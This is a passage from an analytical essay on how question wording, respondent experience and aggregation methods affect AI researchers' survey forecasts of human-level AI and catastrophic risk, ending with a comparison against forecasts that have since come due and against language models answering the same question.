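These answers are compatible, since the second question covers more outcomes and more time. The participants also don't seem to have made up their numbers on the spot. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the sceptics' small estimates were consistent with one another. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

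The sceptics also gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. So they expected powerful AI this century and saw a substantial danger from it, but thought the danger would almost certainly come later or not cause extinction. The institute changed the deadline and the outcome together, so the sceptics' answers don't show which mattered more. In the ESPAI, a hundred-year limit lowered the mean only slightly. Either few AI researchers share the sceptics' view of the timing, or few considered the timing when they answered.

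## Seniority, prior thought and safety experience

If wording effects come from unformed views, they should be smaller among researchers who have more experience of AI or have thought more about its risks. AI Impacts has published a good deal on how these groups' estimates differ, but that doesn't show how much their estimates depend on wording. Suppose junior researchers put HLMI 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. If senior researchers answered 40 and 80, their forecasts would be later but proportionally just as sensitive to the format. If they answered 30 both times, their average would match the juniors', but the format would have no effect on them.

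### Senior researchers' estimates

On the overall-impact question in 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. Grace and colleagues report the same share for groups of increasing seniority:

| Measure | Lowest bar | Middle bar | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100+: 62.3% | 1,000+: 59.0% | 10,000+: 56.3% |
| Start of PhD | by 2018: 58.8% | by 2013: 58.5% | by 2003: 54.7% |
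| Years in current field | 5+: 54.4% | 10+: 51.4% | 20+: 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That seems right for citations and PhD dates, since all six shares are within 5 points of the overall share. They don't give the group sizes, but they looked up public details such as citations for only 369 respondents. If 30 of those people had at least 10,000 citations, chance alone would typically move that group's share by 9 points. Highly cited authors were less likely to take part, but more responses from them would hardly have changed the result, because the share for authors with 1,000 citations is so close to the overall share.

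Years in the field seem to matter more. The groups overlap, since anyone with 20 years' experience is also counted in the other two, and this hides part of the difference. The median respondent had worked in their area for 5 years, so at least half of respondents should be in the group with 5 or more years' experience. If that group's share is 54.4% and the overall share is 57.8%, the share among newer researchers must be at least 61%.

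Among researchers with 20 or more years of experience, 48% gave an estimate of at least 5%, so the group's median was below the headline figure of 5%. If the group had 100 members, a true share slightly above half could easily have come out as 48%. These researchers may have given lower estimates because they had watched earlier predictions about AI fail, or because they trained before many people discussed AI safety. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

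In 2023, neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, and Grace and colleagues found the same in 2016. The region where people took their first degree had a much stronger effect. In the 2016 regression, respondents educated in North America put HLMI almost three times as far away as those educated in Asia, after adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and question format. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia forecast HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. On the extinction-or-disempowerment question, the median was 10% for respondents educated in Asia and 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. Respondents in industry and academia both had a median of 5%.

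These regional differences are some evidence that the survey's wording didn't entirely determine respondents' answers. If it had, where they had studied shouldn't have mattered. But the differences may come from general attitudes to technology or a habit of using larger numbers, rather than from estimates respondents had already made.

### Researchers who had thought about it more

All ESPAI respondents rate how much they have thought about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society, on the same five-point scale used for the timing of HLMI. The lowest answer is "I can't remember thinking about this", and the next is that the subject has come up in conversation a few times. With all versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question combined, the median estimate was 5% among respondents who chose one of these two answers and 9% among those who had thought about the subject "a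 lot" or "a great deal".

The difference is probably smaller than it looks. Few people answer exactly 9%, so a median of 9% means that close to half the group answered 10% or more, compared with about 47% of all respondents.

Respondents who said they had thought little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this to argue that worried researchers did not create the headline result by taking part in greater numbers, and that argument is convincing. But a group with few settled estimates can evidently arrive at a median of 5%, so the overall median is poor evidence that the other respondents had settled estimates.

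Grace and colleagues also report a far larger difference between these groups, this time on the overall-impact question:

| Gave more than 10% to | Little or very little thought (621 people) | A lot or a great deal of thought (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

These figures contradict others in the same appendix. Grace and colleagues give a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less. If 71% of the first group had answered above 10%, its median would have been above 10%. They also give a median of 15% for an extremely good outcome among people who had thought more, which is impossible if only 41% of that group answered above 10%.

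The figures in the table don't fit the whole sample either. They imply that 211 of the 621 respondents who had thought less about the subject (34%) and 790 of the 1,113 who had thought more (71%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, a total of 1,001 people. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, about 1,027 people, did so. That leaves about 26 among the remaining 970, most of whom had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought. Fewer than 3% of these 970 would have answered 10% or more, a much lower share than in either of the other groups.

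Most likely, someone swapped the two figures in the right-hand column. If so, 71% of those who had thought more gave a high probability to an extremely good outcome and 41% to an extremely bad one, which fits their medians of 15% and 5%. The combined share for extremely bad outcomes would then be 38.5%, almost exactly the overall figure. The share among the remaining 970 people would be about 37%, between those of the two groups, as expected. "More than 10%" must also be a mistake for "at least 10%", because the median for extremely good outcomes among people who had thought less is exactly 10%, and 68% of a group can't be above its median.

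The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same four figures, so the mistake probably dates from the first version. In the caption, they describe the figures as printed and call the differences substantial. AI Impacts has since written that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers", which fits the figures much better if they are swapped. Anyone could check by recalculating the four percentages from the anonymised answers, which are online.

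With the figures swapped, people who had thought more were 7 percentage points more likely, not 37, to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. This difference is modest, though still unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 2.9). Grace and colleagues point out that its cause is also unclear, because people who are already worried may think about the subject more.

### Researchers who know about AI safety

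AI Impacts has not published separate results for people who work on AI safety. It reasons that they can't be much more than 10% of respondents, because only 10.3% said the social impacts of such machines had been a particular interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament included 15 experts on existential risk in general, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. Grace and colleagues give confidence intervals of 1.9% to 14% for the first median and 0.49% to 10% for the second, so the two groups may not differ.

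*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small survey that examined safety knowledge directly. The 111 respondents, who had training or work experience in machine learning, rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and its risks. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied.

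Most respondents knew little about safety research. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. For "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

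People who knew AI safety ideas were more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

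The sample makes this hard to judge. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. People who join such a programme are probably already worried about AI, and they then learn the vocabulary of AI safety. The group was also very small. Field's occupation percentages are consistent with 8 safety researchers among 86 people, and the average ratings for safety researchers are all exact sevenths, so those ratings probably come from seven people.

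Even so few people could produce most of the correlation. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. That is a gap of about 1.75 points, and the standard deviation was 1.19. Suppose the safety researchers were also two steps more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 steps. If familiarity and belief were completely unrelated among all the other respondents, the correlation in the full sample would still be about:

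r = −0.09 × 0.91 × (1.75 / 1.19) × (2 / 1.2) ≈ −0.20

Here 0.09 is the safety researchers' share of the sample and 0.91 is everyone else's. The correlation Field found is barely stronger than this. Recalculating Field's correlation without the safety researchers would show whether other AI researchers who know more about safety are also more concerned.

Field's respondents do seem to have had attitudes of some kind. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could simply switch them off. Respondents were asked to rate the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Ratings moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. Field takes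 this as a sign of robust worldviews. But only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

Someone can also have a firm attitude without having a specific probability in mind. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and a person could agree with this whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Field did not ask for probabilities or vary the wording of the statements, so the study can't show whether people who know about AI safety are less sensitive to wording.

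### Does experience reduce the effect of wording?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of wording effects between senior and junior AI researchers, or between those who have thought more and less about the subject. The regression that Grace and colleagues ran on the 2016 answers comes closest, because it includes both question format and seniority. But it treats their effects as separate:

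log(years until HLMI) = a + b × format + c × seniority + other terms

In this model, the fixed-probabilities format shortens everyone's forecast by the same proportion, about 29%, whether they started their PhD last year or in 1980. To let the effect vary, the model needs an additional term, called an interaction:

d × format × seniority

If d is zero, the format matters equally at every level of seniority. If b is negative and d is positive, the effect shrinks as seniority rises. The logarithm is useful because it measures proportional change, so a rise from 40 years to 80 counts the same as a rise from 20 to 40.

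Anyone could estimate this interaction from the ESPAI's public data, and could use prior thought in place of seniority. A simpler test, without fitted curves, would compare the share of people in each format whose answers imply at least a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The share should be the same in both formats, and a researcher could check whether any difference is smaller among people who have thought more about the subject.

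Only the hypothesis of unformed views implies that the format effect should nearly disappear among people who say they have their own views. If vague questions cause the effect, it should be about the same size for everyone. If considerations or judgment biases cause it, it should be smaller among those who have thought more, but still present. A partial reduction would therefore be consistent with several explanations, including a mixture in which some people have views and others don't. In Krosnick and Schuman's experiments, firm opinions moved with wording about as much as weak ones, which is a reason to expect little difference between the groups. Under all these explanations, seniority should matter only if senior researchers have also thought more about the subject.

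An interaction, meaning a difference in the format effect between two groups, is much harder to detect than the format effect itself. A researcher has to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. The result has twice the standard error of a single estimate from the whole sample. In 2016, the standard error of the format effect was 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. The 2023 figures on seniority and HLMI forecasts cover only 229 people with citation data and 208 with data on their time in the field. These groups are similar in size to the 2016 sample, so the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.34.

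A doubling of the forecast, as in 2023, is 0.69 on this scale. If the format doubled the forecasts of less cited researchers and had no effect at all on highly cited ones, the interaction would be 0.69, or about two standard errors. A test with 229 people would detect it only about half the time. The prospects are much better for prior thought, because AI Impacts asked everyone about it:

| Groups compared | People | Standard error | Chance of detecting that the effect vanishes | Chance of detecting that it halves |
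|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and fewer citations | 229 | 0.34 | 53% | 17% |
| Much and little prior thought | About 1,100 | 0.16 | 99% | 57% |

These rough figures are based on the assumptions that the HLMI forecasts were as spread out in 2023 as in 2016, and that the people who gave them had thought about AI as much as the rest of the sample. But they show that finding no interaction with citations would mean very little, while finding none with prior thought would be fairly strong evidence against the idea that the format effect comes only from people who hadn't considered the subject.

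Even comparing respondents by prior thought may not be informative for the catastrophe questions. The share answering at least 10% was only about 4 points higher for the loss-of-control version than for the general version. Chance would typically make that gap differ by about 6 points between people who had thought more and people who had thought less, which is more than the gap itself.

The published medians allow one crude comparison. People who had thought little gave a median of 5% on both the overall-impact question and the extinction-or-disempowerment question. Those who had thought more gave medians of 5% and 9%, respectively. So the group that had thought more seems to have changed its answers more between the two questions, although it should have changed them less if the hypothesis of unformed views were right. The evidence is weak, because the questions differ in meaning and a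 median can jump when a few answers change. People who had thought more may also have had good reasons to answer the two questions differently, while some of the others may have simply written 5 both times.

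## Whether survey medians count as expert judgment

A large sample can turn poor guesses into a good estimate, but only if people's errors are independent. Suppose HLMI is really 30 years away, and each researcher misses it by a random amount, typically 20 years. Guesses that are too early mostly cancel guesses that are too late, so the average improves as more people answer. If the question also makes everyone answer 8.5 years too late, a larger sample won't remove that error. The ESPAI's two timing formats gave 17 and 34 years for the same event, so at least one of them must be wrong by 8.5 years or more.

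| People | Random error in the average | Error shared by everyone | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 8.5 years | 21.7 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 8.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 1,700 | 0.5 years | 8.5 years | 8.5 years |

A survey average's total error is the square root of the sum of its squared sampling error and squared bias. In 2023, about 1,700 researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Asking ten times as many would have reduced the sampling error but not the bias from the question's wording, so the average would have been little closer to the truth. Taking the median instead of the mean limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it doesn't help when the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction.

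Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but they acknowledge that large wording effects suggest "even aggregate answers" to any one question are a poor guide. Their charts show only the error from noise in individual predictions, not the error from question wording. The shaded band around each pooled forecast is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered. Adamczewski worries that casual readers may mistake the band for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

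### One date or several

Adamczewski's solution is to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, which reaches a 20% chance in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The 2073 date is much later than the published 2047 for HLMI partly because of this pooling and partly because he took the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. He has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement.

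Adamczewski bases his case for pooling on how people use the results. Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, and he checked which dates appeared in 20 articles that cite the preprint. Seven gave at least one date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. If the choice of date in those six had been random, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance that all six gave HLMI.

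They weren't necessarily looking for the more dramatic number. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, its date comes first in the abstract, and "high-level machine intelligence" sounds more like what most writers on AI want to know about. But they told their readers that AI researchers expect machines to match people by 2047 without mentioning that a similar question gave 2116.

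The objection to pooling is that the combined estimate, 2073, doesn't correspond to any question researchers were asked. If they understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different events, as some probably did, combining the answers is like averaging the dates of two elections. The result also depends on an arbitrary weight. Adamczewski weighted the two questions equally by resampling the FAOL answers. Without resampling, 69% of the pooled answers would have been about HLMI.

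Adamczewski admits that "purists" might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He replies that any useful result requires some aggregation, and that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to that too.

But there is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Both formats concern the same event, so the disagreement between them is error, which averaging may reduce. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. If HLMI takes between 17 and 34 years, their pooled forecast of 24 years will be at most 10 years off, whereas someone who relied on the wrong format could be off by 17. If HLMI takes only 8 years, the pooled forecast will be 16 years too late, compared with 9 years for the fixed-probabilities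 format alone.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL may be partly a difference in meaning, which averaging hides. It seems better to pool the question formats, keep the two definitions separate, and give both dates in the headline, as in "2047 or 2116, depending on the definition". An author who needs a single number will still pick one, but is more likely to notice the choice. Adamczewski would rather people quoted two points on the curve than one year. A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. He reports that the middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

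The choice of average also affects estimates of catastrophe. On the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, the 2023 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some forecasting specialists recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. Adamczewski illustrates it with forecasts of 1% and 10%. Their ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1%.

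This method can't produce a figure for the ESPAI's general version. According to Kauk, researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%, and the product of zero odds and infinite odds is undefined. An analyst could replace the 0s and 100s with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%, but the choice of values would largely determine the result. The 5% figure therefore depends on how one chooses to summarise conflicting answers, as well as on the wording of the question.

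### The authors and their critics

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions among the survey's most serious weaknesses and says readers should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates". She would rather the forecasts prompt urgent, more careful analysis than have anyone act on the exact figures. She sees two uses for them. They show that some people who work in AI worry about it destroying humanity, contrary to a common claim that would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. And governments have to rely on some guess about the future whenever they decide to speed up or regulate a technology, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the field.

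Her first use of the survey is to refute the claim that "no researcher is worried". This requires only that a fair number of them are, and a wording effect would have to be enormous to create all of that concern. Her second use requires much more, because a thousand informed guesses are better than one official's hunch only if the guesses reflect some knowledge and the question hasn't biased them all in the same direction.

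Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quotes several researchers who think the questions do that. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI could do.

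The survey's results count against two of these points. Only the overall-impact question assumes HLMI, and it had the lowest mean in 2023, so that assumption can't explain the high estimates on the other three. The loss-of-control version does include a mechanism, at least in outline, and people gave it higher probabilities than the general version. Research on unpacked descriptions suggests that describing a detailed route to extinction would raise the estimates further. The question's vagueness probably isn't inflating the answers, though Van Erven may be right that it is too vague to answer well.

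Dietterich's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Asking for the probability of human extinction implies that the question is worth asking, and someone with no number in mind may infer that zero would be a foolish answer. Every version of ESPAI asks for this probability, so comparing versions can't reveal the effect of asking. The many respondents who answered 0% evidently weren't swayed, but others may have been. One test would be to give a random half of respondents a list of possible causes of extinction that includes AI among others, such as pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war.

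A 2022 survey of computational linguists shows how different results can look with another type of question. Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed, as Grace and colleagues report. A journalist could write "most researchers reject AI catastrophe" from that survey and "most researchers see a risk of AI catastrophe" from the ESPAI, where 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

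The two results may not conflict, because a person who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably decline to call it plausible. In 2023, 38% of ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance, close to the linguists' 36%. These were different people answering about different outcomes, so the match could be a coincidence. But it suggests that some of the apparent majority comes from drawing the line at 5%.

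Grace and colleagues asked 671 ESPAI respondents how far people's concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This would be a strange result if the questionnaire had pushed everyone towards the views of worried people.

Other critics are concerned about who ran the survey and who answered it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, says some people in AI are uneasy about the influence of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors helped to fund AI Impacts. Funders could affect the results only through the questions or the sample. Grace says she sent the 2022 invitations under several combinations of affiliations and logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI. She says she saw no systematic difference in response rates, but that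 this was not a careful experiment. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspects that junior people are more likely to reply. Highly cited authors did reply less often, but their answers on catastrophe were much like everyone else's.

Discarding the survey numbers, as some people would, wouldn't produce the more careful analysis that both Dietterich and Grace want. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. They don't have to justify their answers, and he would rather fund research into each risk. He is surely right about the respondents, who took a median of 16 minutes over the entire survey. But until somebody does the more careful work, officials will rely on impressions from colleagues and newspapers,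 and those impressions depend on wording too. Evidence that researchers' forecasts are usually wrong would be a better reason to discard the numbers.

### Forecasts that have come due

Early evidence on the accuracy of researchers' forecasts was encouraging. The 2016 survey asked when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with events and concluded that researchers had got progress "just right". Levermore (2023) also scored these forecasts, but warned that some of the judgments were subjective and that short-term accuracy may be weak evidence of long-term accuracy.

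The next group of respondents did worse. In a comment on the forum post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one reader called the 2022 milestone forecasts "total garbage". Respondents had forecast five years for some milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had clearly reached already. The commenter suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. Respondents may have read some milestones more strictly than the commenter did, but a forecast of five years for something that already exists is a bad sign in supposed experts. The forecasts had also moved in the wrong direction, with later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues compared.

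The milestone with the longest forecast in 2023 was for an AI to solve one problem from a list of famous unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The pooled forecast put a 50% chance on this happening within 27 years, by around 2050.

It took less than three. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

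A strict judge might question whether the condition "without more input from humans" was met, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The following month's results fit the milestone better. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Retraction Watch (October 2026) counted solutions or progress on 372 of them in the resulting manuscripts.

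A forecast with a median of 27 years can be reasonable even if the milestone arrives in three. If the chance were the same every year, that median would imply a 7% chance in the first three years. Judging forecasters by a milestone chosen because it came early also makes them look worse than scoring all their forecasts would. Researchers expected it to take 22 years before AI could routinely prove publishable theorems, a milestone that also required AI to come up with the theorems. The 2026 results mostly answer questions that mathematicians had already asked, so they don't clearly meet that milestone. They also have no bearing on the 17 years that researchers gave for a machine to install the wiring in a house.

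However, a broader comparison of forecasts supports the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

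If events came early, the fixed-probabilities format was closer to the truth, because it gives earlier dates. But it may have been right by accident, since a format that halved everyone's actual estimate would do well only when progress was fast. It would have to beat the fixed-years format on late events too to show that it draws out what researchers know. Psychologists' tests on quantities with known values slightly favour the fixed-years format.

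Choosing the better format would not have helped much either. The formats differed by a factor of two for HLMI, but the forecast for the mathematics problem was too long by a factor of nine. Researchers also got the order wrong. They put HLMI 24 years away, three years before the mathematics problem, but AI has solved the problem and still can't do every task that people can. A format that shortens every forecast by the same proportion would not change the order. Respondents seem to have assumed that solving a famous problem would require something close to general human ability, and changing the format would not have corrected that assumption.

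### Why catastrophe can't be scored

None of this shows which catastrophe wording is best, because respondents did not predict a date in any version. A person can also be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about how it will affect us. Superforecasters gave much lower odds of AI-caused extinction than AI experts did, and they have turned out to underestimate AI progress. That is a reason to trust their extinction odds less if those odds depended on slow progress, but it matters little if they expect people to keep control of even very capable machines.

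More time won't settle the question either. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 5% over the next century, spread evenly, and another puts it at 0.1%. The first gives a 99.5% chance of a decade without catastrophe, and the second gives 99.99%. A safe decade would favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.005, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

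Researchers can score forecasts about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% of respondents put the chance at 40% or less. They also asked whether any leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Accurate forecasts on such questions would give some reason to trust researchers' views about danger, although someone could predict every step correctly and still misjudge whether those steps lead to catastrophe.

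### When language models repeat the survey

Language models have become a new source of apparent agreement since the last published ESPAI. In November 2026, Kauk put the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question to 241 models from 33 developers, repeating it five times at each reasoning setting a model had. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question were five times as spread out.

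Kauk concludes that the answer is "unlikely to be an independent judgment", so the agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 independent experts. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of their explanations, and may have drawn on them in others without saying so. Developers train models on overlapping collections of text, which may well include the ESPAI's results and the many articles about them. A model can therefore learn a survey median from press coverage and give it as its own estimate, so a reader who treats rough agreement between researchers and models as further evidence may be counting the same opinion twice.

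The error formula for groups shows how little such agreement is worth. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kauk doesn't estimate *r* for these models. If *r* were 0.5, the 241 models would provide about as much information as two independent judges, and adding another thousand would barely change that.

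The models' median is 10% and the researchers' was 5%, so the models can't simply be repeating the ESPAI headline figure. Part of the difference may be a wording effect. Kauk used the ESPAI's sentence word for word, but the same prompt also described four ways that AI might cause a catastrophe, with examples such as engineered diseases and AI systems that seek power. The researchers who answered the general version saw no such list. If models respond to unpacked descriptions as people do, the list could have raised their estimates. The models chose loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, and the researchers' median was also 10% for the version that named it.

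Some of Kauk's results are harder to attribute to copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More reasoning hardly changed the estimate, but it widened the range that models considered possible, mostly upwards. Kauk suggests that capable models may have begun to understand what they can do, but adds that the data don't show this. Newer models agree with each other more closely, which is consistent with either growing insight or more shared training data.

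A single prompt can't show whether a model's estimate is firm or taken from others. Kauk proposes varying the wording, which works much better with language models than with researchers because a model can answer a hundred versions of a question with no memory of the earlier ones. If a model's estimate were 10% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when shown a list of rare events, it would be shifting with the wording as the college graduates' estimates did. A developer could also train a model without the published surveys to find out how much they contribute to its estimate.

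### Which claims survive rewording

Some common claims about the ESPAI hold up however AI Impacts asked the question, and others depend on one version.

| Claim about AI researchers | What happens under other wordings |
|---|---|
| At least half see a 5% or greater chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Holds on all four ESPAI questions, but only as a percentage |
| Most want society to give AI safety research more priority | Holds with or without an extra example of such research |
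| Between 2022 and 2023, they came to expect human-level AI sooner | Holds for both tasks and occupations |
| Between 2022 and 2023, they became less worried about catastrophe | Fails: the mean fell on one question and rose slightly on another |
| Most see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe | Depends on the question: 38% to 51% |
| They expect human-level AI by 2047 | Depends on the question: 2040 or 2057 by format, 2116 for occupations |
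| They put the risk of human extinction at 5% | Untested: no version asked about extinction alone |

The claim about safety research depends least on numbers that people may have made up. Respondents chose from five options between "much less" and "much more". The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 36% chose "more", 34% chose "much more", and only 8% wanted less. A person can firmly hold the view that there should be more safety research without having put a percentage on catastrophe. The share choosing "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. However, AI Impacts varied only the list of examples, and a question that mentioned the cost of the extra research might find less support.

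A survey can measure a change in forecasts correctly even when the forecasts are wrong, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out. If a question format makes everyone answer 8.5 years too late in both 2022 and 2023, the difference between the two forecasts is still right. This is a good reason for AI Impacts to keep asking its old questions in their old words, including the ones with known faults. The comparison works only if the rest of the questionnaire also stays the same, and the questions about everyday risks that AI Impacts added in 2023 may have invalidated it for the overall-impact question.
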